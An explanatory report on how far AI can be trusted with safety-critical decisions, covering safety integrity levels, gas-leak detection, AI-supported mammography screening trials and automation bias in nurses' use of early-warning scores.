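# AI in safety-critical decisions: where it is suitable and where it is not

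## What makes a decision safety-critical, and the roles a machine can play in it

A decision is safety-critical when a failure in it can kill or injure people or cause a major release of hazardous material. Reactor operators, airline pilots, radiologists reading scans and ships' officers loading chemicals all make such decisions. Machines have long been used in this work. Pressure switches shut down boilers, for example, and autopilots hold aircraft on course. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data, is newer, and the practical question is how much of a safety-critical decision people should hand to it. An AI system can sort cases into categories. It can have an advisory role, supplying information or a recommendation while a person decides. Or it can have authority, the power to make a decision take effect without a person's approval. Some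 decisions may also require judging the whole situation, which current systems do not do reliably.

### How rarely a safety system may fail

Hazardous industries express "safe enough" as a number. In process plants the number usually comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, which has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when gas escapes. If the function is needed once a year or less, engineers state the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or operates continuously, they state the number of dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety in the Process Industry*, a guide from a maker of industrial sensors, gives both scales, and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* adds the factor by which each level reduces the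 risk.

| Level | Chance of failing when called on | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Chance of a dangerous failure in an hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
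| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The comparable figure for an AI system is its miss rate, the share of real dangers that it fails to detect. Comparing its accuracy with these figures is usually a mistake, because accuracy counts every reading, while the chance of failing when called on counts only the occasions when the danger is real. Suppose a detector takes 10,000 readings and gas is escaping during ten of them. If the detector never raises the alarm, it is right 99.9% of the time, but its miss rate is 100%.

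HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action once in every ten demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a designer may be able to claim one in a hundred at best. These figures are planning conventions from an old text, not measurements. If a detector that fails once in 1,000 demands relies on an operator who fails once in ten, the pair still fails about once in ten. So a safety function that depends on a person stays near the bottom of the scale however good the machine is. This is a reason to give machines authority, and it also means that "a person makes the final decision" is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds.

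Civil aviation is at the far end of the same scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made around the certification of Concorde. They started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused one in ten of these, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and allotted each an equal share, which gave one per billion hours. The figure therefore applies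 to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. A design must also have no single failure that is catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability, and a manufacturer whose calculations meet the figure still falls short if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test by flying, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the rates of individual parts. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, but only if their failures are independent. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

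### Software written to a specification, and software trained on data

Physical parts wear out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements or the code, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call these systematic failures and guard against them by controlling how people do the work. They write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code. A gas shutdown program, for example, might contain the rule "if two of the three detectors exceed the limit, close the valve", which a reviewer can find in the code and compare with the requirement.

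A trained model has no such line. Developers collect examples, perhaps a year of sensor recordings that technicians have labelled "leak" or "no leak". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, which may number from thousands to many billions, until its outputs match the labels well enough. The data therefore serves as part of the specification. If the recordings contain no leak in heavy rain, the development process has not settled what the model should output in that case, and nobody may notice the gap until it occurs.

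This also weakens the usual remedy of installing duplicate systems. Two models trained on the same recordings are likely to have the same gap, and unless their makers can show otherwise, the aviation rule would treat their joint failure as a single failure.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), its successor clarifies how the standard relates to AI, and voting on it closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts software into three technology classes. The standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope clause does not extend the standard to class III. The companion's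 volume of worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. A note in the BSI draft says engineers may assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III, so buyers can encounter a product with a genuine SIL rating that covers the processor but not the model running on it.

A narrow classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories fixed in advance, such as "leak", "no leak" and "faulty sensor". Because the categories are fixed, a tester can run the classifier on cases with known answers and count its misses and false alarms. A language model is trained on text and answers in free text, and people can use it for many tasks. It can take in a shift log, a maintenance permit and a typed question from the control room, none of which the leak classifier accepts. Its errors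 are harder to count, because an answer may be right in three sentences and dangerously wrong in the fourth, a small change in the question may change the answer, and someone qualified has to read each reply to score it. The two kinds of model therefore need different evidence, and a good result for one is little guide to how the other will perform.

### Four stages of a decision, and a gas alarm

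In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do best and what machines do best. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a March 2026 column in The Straits Times, recalls the list as an early attempt to work out which parts of a decision should go to a machine. Fitts credited people with perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines with speed, force, repetition and calculation. Such a list goes out of date as machines gain new abilities. For example, image classifiers are now built to perceive patterns in images, which was a human strength in 1951.

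The list has a second weakness that newer entries would not fix. It assumes that a person's remaining work stays the same once a machine takes over the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the opposite premise, that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to walk the plant and now watches a screen has less information to judge by. People also tend to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is called automation bias.

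Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

The first stage is gathering information. Conventional detectors measure gas concentration at fixed points, while an image classifier connected to an infrared camera could pick out a plume drifting between them. A miss at this stage is the hardest to recover from because the later stages have nothing to work on.

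At the analysis stage, a model could combine readings from sixty detectors with wind direction and pipe pressure, and output "leak at the north compressor" or "sensor drifting out of calibration". A person still decides how to respond.

Choosing means deciding whether to isolate one section, shut down the whole unit, evacuate, or send someone with a handheld meter. A language model might rank these options and give reasons. Its role is advisory as long as the operator is free to reject the ranking and has the time and information to do so.

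Acting is closing the valve. If the model's choice goes straight to the valve, the model has authority.

A machine's authority is separate from its sophistication, though people often confuse the two. An ordinary automatic trip, which closes a valve when the concentration passes a set point, has complete authority and almost no intelligence. An elaborate model used at the analysis stage may have no authority, or it may have some that nobody meant to give it. For example, plants suffer from floods of alarms, and HSE recommends filtering and grouping them so that operators can keep up, with controls to ensure that suppressed alarms come back when they matter. If a trained model controls that filter, each alarm it suppresses is a decision to do nothing, made without any person's approval.

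The time available further limits which role a machine can play. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) use a "last time to decide" for power grids, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If escaping gas will reach a furnace in five minutes and the valve takes one minute to close, the operator has four minutes to understand the alarm and respond. If the gas will arrive in seventy seconds, the operator has ten seconds, which is too little time for the machine's role to be advisory in practice.

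AI can also be used outside the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers two such arrangements as well as AI inside the function. In the first, AI runs the equipment and a conventional safety function guards it. The plain gas trip could fill this role, as a separate and simpler system that can override the AI. The trip needs its own sensors and power supply, or a defence against faults that would disable both systems at once. It also needs a safe state to put the equipment in. Closing a valve is often enough, but some processes stay safe only while something keeps working, such as emergency cooling. In the second arrangement, engineers use AI to design the safety function, for instance by having a language model draft the list of hazards before anyone builds the plant. The model does not control any valves, but if its list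 omits a hazard, the plant may lack a trip it needs.

### Making "contextual judgement" testable

People who doubt that AI belongs in a control room often say that the work needs contextual judgement. The claim is hard to dispute because people could say the same of nearly any task, but we can test it by breaking contextual judgement into four features.

The first is that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. One test is to give one group of experienced operators only the inputs that the AI system would receive, and a second group the full scene. If the second group makes different and better decisions, the inputs omit relevant facts. Mussi and colleagues, who drew up scenarios with grid, railway and air traffic organisations, give plausible examples. Protests and major public events can disrupt a power grid, and a railway dispatcher may check a proposed timetable against "additional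 contextual information not integrated into the AI system".

Second, the meaning of one fact depends on others. A raised gas reading is routine while a technician is calibrating the sensor, but an emergency while a welder is working beside it. To check for this, a tester can change one fact at a time and see whether its effect on the experts' answer depends on the rest. On its own, this is the weakest reason for keeping AI out, because trained models handle such combinations well when their inputs include all the facts and their training data contain enough of the combinations.

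The third mark is that the decision-maker must weigh aims against each other. For example, shutting down the whole unit stops the leak but may cut off cooling to the unit next door. If several experts given the same facts disagree, and justify their answers by ranking the aims differently, there is no single correct label for training or scoring a model. A company can settle some of these disagreements beforehand by openly setting priorities, which a machine may then apply.

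Last, the situation may be unlike past ones. Developers can hold back whole sites or whole years from the training data and measure how much worse the system performs on them. This is only a partial test, because the held-back data also comes from the past.

Mussi and colleagues drew their scenarios from a workshop with the organisations that run these networks, so the scenarios are good evidence that conflicting aims, uncertain forecasts and outside events are common in the work. They do not measure how well people or AI systems cope with these conditions. It is hard to show that an AI system is safe for a task that has all four marks. That does not mean people do the task reliably, and the one-in-ten assumption for plant operators is a reason to check whether they do.

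Many tasks have only some of these marks. Closing a valve when gas reaches a set concentration has none, which is why plants gave that task to simple devices long ago. Telling a leak from a drifting sensor has the second mark, and also the fourth if the plant has just changed its process. Deciding whether to evacuate the houses outside the plant at night, in a storm, has all four. One gas leak can require all three tasks within a few minutes, so the case for or against AI has to be made separately for each.

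## Reading mammograms: a narrow question with a checkable answer

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every few years to women without symptoms, to find cancers while they are small. Whoever reads the images decides only whether the woman should come back for further tests. About six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer, so readers spend most of their time on normal images. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each examination, and many countries are short of radiologists. The AI tools that programmes are now adding are narrow classifiers trained on mammograms, not language models.

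### From the image to a decision

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is a randomised trial within Sweden's national programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happens to each examination:

1. A radiographer takes two images of each breast.
2. Software called Transpara analyses the images and gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
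3. The score determines the number of readers. One radiologist reads an examination that scores 1 to 9, and two radiologists read one that scores 10.
4. From a score of 8 upwards, the software also marks suspicious spots. The radiologist reads the images without the marks first and then switches them on.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for tests, or takes a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

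The score ranks examinations by how suspicious they are and does not give the probability of cancer. It is calibrated to assign each value to about a tenth of examinations, so a 10 means that the examination is among the most suspicious tenth, but most women with a 10 do not have cancer.

The AI's role in recall was advisory. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and the radiologists still recalled only 39% of them. But the AI decided a smaller question without anyone's approval, which was whether a second radiologist would look at the images. As a result, more than nine in ten women did not get the second reading they would otherwise have had.

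### Sensitivity, specificity and the rarity of cancer

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reading flags, or 100% minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who turn out to have cancer.

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 600 of them have cancer, and the reading has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

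| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 480 | 1,988 | 2,468 |
| Cleared | 120 | 97,412 | 97,532 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 480 divided by 2,468, or 19%, so about one alarm in five is a cancer. It is this low despite a specificity of 98% because women without cancer outnumber women with it by 166 to 1, so a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. In a clinic where one patient in ten had cancer, more than four alarms in five would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value therefore depends as much on the share of people who have the condition, called the base rate, as on the quality of the test.

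Sensitivity also depends on which cancers the researchers count. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, tested a Google system on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service. The system's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only cancers that radiologists had found at that screening. It was 54% when they added every cancer found over the next 39 months, some of which may not have been visible on the original images. The first human reader's sensitivity on the longer count was 44%.

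### Moving the threshold

Someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as an alarm. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, which gives scores up to 100, on 22,673 past examinations from a Swiss programme. Among the 11,773 examinations from one Siemens model, a threshold of 23 caught 67 of 74 cancers and raised about 2,700 false alarms. A threshold of 37 caught 65 cancers and raised about 1,450 false alarms. The higher threshold would have spared about 1,250 women a false alarm and missed two more cancers.

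Judging whether that is a good exchange takes more than statistics. Blum and colleagues chose their thresholds with the Youden index, a common rule that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the worked example, one more cancer found raises sensitivity by 1/600 and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/99,400, so the rule allows about 166 false alarms for each extra cancer found. That rate comes entirely from the rarity of cancer, and nobody has weighed the harm of a late diagnosis against the harm of a needless recall.

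A manufacturer can show what each threshold would do, but the body that runs the screening programme should choose between them, because it has to answer for both missed cancers and unnecessary recalls and knows how many women its clinics can examine. The women who attend also have a stake in the choice. Kelly and colleagues put two members of a patient and public group on their steering committee. They also set a limit in advance on the AI's recall rate, at two percentage points above the first human reader's.

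Thresholds also complicate comparisons between AI and radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises evidence that AI is generally more sensitive than radiologists and slightly less specific. Lowering any system's threshold has that effect, so the pattern alone does not show that the AI is better at telling cancers from normal tissue. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set the threshold so that the AI matched the first reader's specificity. The AI then found 68.3% of the cancers and the first reader found 68.6%.

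### What the Swedish trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The radiologists knew which group the women were in, but the women did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some grow quickly after a clear examination, while others were visible but missed by the readers. The researchers decided beforehand to treat the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more.

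Hernström and colleagues reported detection and workload in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The interval cancer counts in the table come from *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University's announcement of those results.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
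| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, while doing 44% fewer readings and raising almost the same number of false alarms. These figures don't measure how the AI performs alone.

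Gommers and colleagues report that the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is below the trial's 20% limit, so the method passed the test of being no worse. The interval also includes zero difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the count but is too strong a conclusion. The trial used one AI product, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women, so other programmes cannot assume the same result.

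### A larger study without randomisation

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists read mammograms from X-ray machines made by five manufacturers. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Vara, the AI's maker, published the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

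Two radiologists continued to read every examination. Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed a warning only if a radiologist using the software had already judged one of these clear. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. Of those 1,077 women, 204 had cancer. In the AI group, radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations the software had wrongly tagged as normal.

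Eisemann and colleagues estimate that readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, while recalling about the same share of women. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of only about 8%. The two estimates differ because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see which examinations it had tagged "normal" before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

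The researchers corrected for this by weighting the examinations so that the two groups matched on their readers and on the AI's tag. The correction is in the expected direction and held up under several checks, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it. Random assignment would have made the correction unnecessary, because it doesn't depend on how suspicious an image looks. PRAIM is good evidence that the software can work across many sites and machines in everyday practice, but weaker evidence of how many extra cancers the AI caused readers to find. The 2025 paper also came too early to count interval cancers.

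### Referring uncertain cases to people

Vara's software attached no label to examinations between its two extremes. This is a form of referral, in which a model answers only above a confidence limit and people handle the rest. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands used old mammograms to test a stronger version, in which the AI would make some decisions alone. According to Healthcare in Europe, when the AI is confident enough, it clears a woman if it puts her probability of cancer below a threshold and recalls her if it puts the probability above it. Two radiologists read everything else.

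AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the data covered 41,469 examinations from 2003 to 2018, with 332 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The rule would have missed one of these cancers. Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%* reports that the rule would have cut the reading work by about 38% without changing the recall or detection rates. This was a simulation, and Verboom does not think that programmes should yet send women home without a radiologist seeing their images. She said "We're not there yet" in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America.

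The weakness of such a rule lies in how it measures confidence. One measure in the Dutch study was entropy, which depends on the model's own probability of cancer, p, for the most suspicious region:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, and it approaches 0 as p nears 0% or 100%. At a p of 1% it is 0.08, which counts as confident if the limit is, say, 0.1. Entropy depends only on p. If an unfamiliar kind of image leads the model to give a real cancer a probability of 1%, the entropy is the same as for a healthy breast with that estimate, and no radiologist sees the images.

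Errors of this kind appear to be uncommon on familiar images. In the Norwegian study, 26 of 1,254 cancers received the lowest of ten risk scores. Of those, 23 were interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening either, and only three were among the 949 cancers that radiologists did find. The bigger concern is how the AI performs on images unlike the familiar ones.

### When the scanner or the population changes

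Blum and colleagues found that the scanner alone had a large effect on the AI's scores. Cancers had median scores of 75 and 74 on the Siemens and GE machines, but 28 on the Philips machine. With a threshold of 23 for all three machines, the AI failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images. Lowering the threshold to 16 for that machine still left eight unflagged. The researchers suspect the cause is that the manufacturer trained the system mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but they did not test this. Thirty-three cancers is a small sample, but the product's licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference beforehand.

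Kelly and colleagues saw scores shift the other way. In their past data, the Google system would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. They then ran it at two London screening services without letting its output affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second was still well outside the team's own limit.

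The two cases need different fixes. In London, the AI still ranked cancers above normal examinations about as well as before, so a new threshold could correct much of the problem. On the Philips machine, the AI had become worse at separating cancers from normal images, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The programme would have to retrain the model or stop using it on that machine.

Scores that are too high would also be noticed sooner than scores that are too low. Excess alarms show up within days because radiologists have to deal with them. When scores drift downwards, alarms and workload fall, and the missed cancers come to light only months or years later. A programme can get an earlier warning by comparing the scores from each machine. Across all women, the median score was 3 on the Philips machine and 10 and 8 on the others, a gap that would be visible long before any outcomes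 were known.

Differences between groups of women are harder to check. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparity by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but their mixed-ethnicity group included only 21 women with cancer. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which means roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

### Why the task suits AI, and what critics say

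Despite these failures, mammography suits AI better than most safety-critical work. The question is the same for every woman, and there are an enormous number of past cases to draw on. Vara's developers used more than two million images. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that readers missed, so a programme can eventually count both kinds of error.

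Screening also leaves time for a second look, whereas the operator in the gas-leak example had four minutes at most. At the London services, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the screening, and the first radiologist read the images about two days later.

Even here, some relevant facts are not in the images. Of the 1,110 recalls in MASAI's AI group, 169 resulted from symptoms the women had reported. A system that analyzes only the X-rays could not have made those decisions.

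Critics worry most about overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have caused harm. The concern is mainly about cancers "in situ", which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. In PRAIM, the estimated rate of the most common in situ type rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI. The rise in invasive cancers was smaller and could be due to chance. MASAI's results are more reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers found with AI, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ type than the group screened without AI. A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

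The final results leave doubt about how much the extra detections helped, though. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening round might have caught many of the remaining 65 anyway, and some might never have caused harm. MASAI's higher sensitivity does not show which cancers mattered, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Results from the next round would help, because if AI brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should then find fewer cancers among the same women. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, also calls for studies of later rounds.

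Radiologists might also lose the ability to read mammograms without AI, which they still need when the software fails. In MASAI, it failed on 342 examinations, which radiologists then read in the ordinary way. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, places breast screening among the medical tasks with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI, but that evidence doesn't show how well radiologists who use AI read without it. MASAI doesn't show this either, because its sessions were assigned at random and radiologists kept reading about half of them unaided. Programmes could have radiologists read a smaller share of sessions without AI and use cases with known outcomes to check for decline, though this would give up some of the time saved.

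Rare cancers are hard to study statistically because even a trial of 100,000 women includes few of them. MASAI's radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so the lower number deserves attention, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The trial provides almost no evidence about rarer types, and included only one angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels. Radiologists also see few such cases, so removing the AI would not solve the problem.

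Keeping a radiologist on every examination, as MASAI did, gives a woman with an unusual tumour a reader whose errors do not come from the AI's training data. But in MASAI that reader was only partly independent of the AI, because the radiologists could see its risk score while they read, and the researchers intended the score to influence them.

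## Warning nurses about patients in danger: when people follow wrong advice

A hospital patient who is about to deteriorate may show only small changes at first, such as a heart rate that climbs slowly for several hours. A nurse looking after many patients can miss them. Early warning software uses each patient's measurements to estimate how likely the patient is to need emergency care. The estimate is only advice, so the hospital relies on the nurse to notice when it is wrong. The nurse usually has less time for this than a radiologist reading a mammogram. Most early warning tools are narrow models that produce a score, though some of the newer experiments on how people use AI advice involve language models.

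### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested what happens when such software is wrong. In 2025, they published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* and described it in an AI Frontiers article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*.

The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale up to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The researchers varied the help that the AI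 gave:

- no help
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured each change against the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies without AI. Suppose people working alone rate emergencies 7 and non-emergencies 4, a gap of three points. A 100% loss then means that the AI moves a rating three points in the wrong direction, so an emergency gets the 4 that a non-emergency would normally get. The researchers report that participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies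 for non-emergencies, and the reverse.

Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, so they did not protect people from wrong predictions, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations shown without a prediction influenced people in the same directions as predictions did, but less strongly.

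Misleading predictions led participants astray even on cases that they handled easily alone and the algorithm struggled with. A human check should work best on such cases, because the person can see what the machine gets wrong. Follow-up analyses indicated that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers think the predictions changed how people thought about the patient, and they do not blame a lack of effort or a conscious decision to let the AI decide.

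Nearly all the participants were students, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would respond. The cases were from the past, so participants could not see the patients in person. The experiment measured how much harm a misleading prediction does, but a hospital would also need to know how often its own software makes one.

A low rate of misleading predictions could be hard to spot in the overall results. Suppose nine predictions in ten bring a 60% gain and the tenth, a misleading one, brings a 108% loss, which are the midpoints of the study's two ranges. The average is a 43% gain. A hospital that looked only at the average would consider the software a success, although the patients with misleading predictions would have been better off without it.

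### Two ways to rely too much on a machine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, divides errors from automation bias into two kinds in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). An error of commission means following incorrect advice, as when a nurse calls an emergency team to a stable patient. An error of omission means failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Omissions are harder to catch on a ward, because a low score looks the same whether the patient is healthy or the software has misjudged them. The FDA adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because people have less time to consider anything else.

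Automation bias affects more than nurses and students. The Straits Times describes a simulated emergency in which students followed a robot away from the fire exits, and a test at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

Following the machine is often sensible. A nurse who has seen fifty correct scores has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and rechecking every score would take time from other patients. Because this habit misleads people in only a few cases, the bias is hard to remove by telling them to be careful.

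People can also rely on a machine too little. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a 2020 article on AI tools for nurses, describes alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many go off for patients who are clearly not at risk, and nurses grow tired of them. As in breast screening, most alarms for a rare condition are false. Lowering the threshold adds more false alarms, which gives nurses more reason to ignore the next alert.

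### How much a human check adds

Suppose an AI system misses 10% of emergencies, and a nurse working alone misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 20%, or 2%. Now suppose that the nurse simply follows the AI in 80% of the emergencies it misses and judges alone in the rest. For 1,000 emergencies, the figures are:

| | Errors independent | Nurse follows the AI in 80% of its misses |
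|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the AI misses | 100 | 100 |
| Nurse accepts the AI's low score | 0 | 80 |
| Nurse judges alone | 100 | 20 |
| Nurse judges alone and misses | 20 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 20 | 84 |

The pair now miss 8.4% of emergencies, more than four times as many as a designer who assumed independence would expect. The nurse has rescued only 16 of the 100 patients the AI missed. In general, if a is the AI's miss rate, n is the nurse's, and f is the share of the AI's misses in which the nurse follows it:

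share missed by both = a × [f + (1 − f) × n]

When f is high, the nurse's skill has little effect on the joint miss rate. A better nurse, who missed only 10% of emergencies when working alone, would lower the joint rate from 8.4% to 8.2%. Halving f to 40% with the original nurse would lower it to 5.2%.

The 8.4% is also correct only if the nurse acts on every correct warning. Suppose the nurse ignores the AI in one case out of five, whether it is right or wrong. Of the 900 emergencies that the AI flags, the nurse then judges 180 alone and misses 36. Adding the earlier 84 gives 120 missed emergencies. The nurse alone would have missed 200 and the AI alone 100, so together they do better than the nurse but worse than the AI.

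To outperform the AI, the nurse has to overrule it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The Ohio State participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong. Some emergencies are also hard for everyone, for instance when a crucial measurement is missing from the record, so the nurse and the AI err on the same cases even without automation bias.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why people are badly placed to catch a machine's errors. Designers automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable. Yet they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

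People do both of these jobs poorly. They cannot stay focused for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Automation leaves them the hardest part of the work, but when they have to take over, they are out of practice and lack an up-to-date picture of the process because they have not been running it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in.

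A nurse who once scanned every chart and now responds to scores gets less practice at noticing a patient's slow decline. Patients still depend on that skill when the software misjudges them. Losing it would take months or years, whereas the Ohio State participants went wrong within ten cases. Automation bias and loss of skill are separate problems, and a hospital that keeps its nurses well practised may still have a problem with automation bias.

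The nurse may also take the blame. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person with little real control over an automated system is blamed when it fails.

### When people with AI do worse than one of them alone

The Ohio State study covers one task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

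The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
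| The better of the two, in deciding tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creating tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

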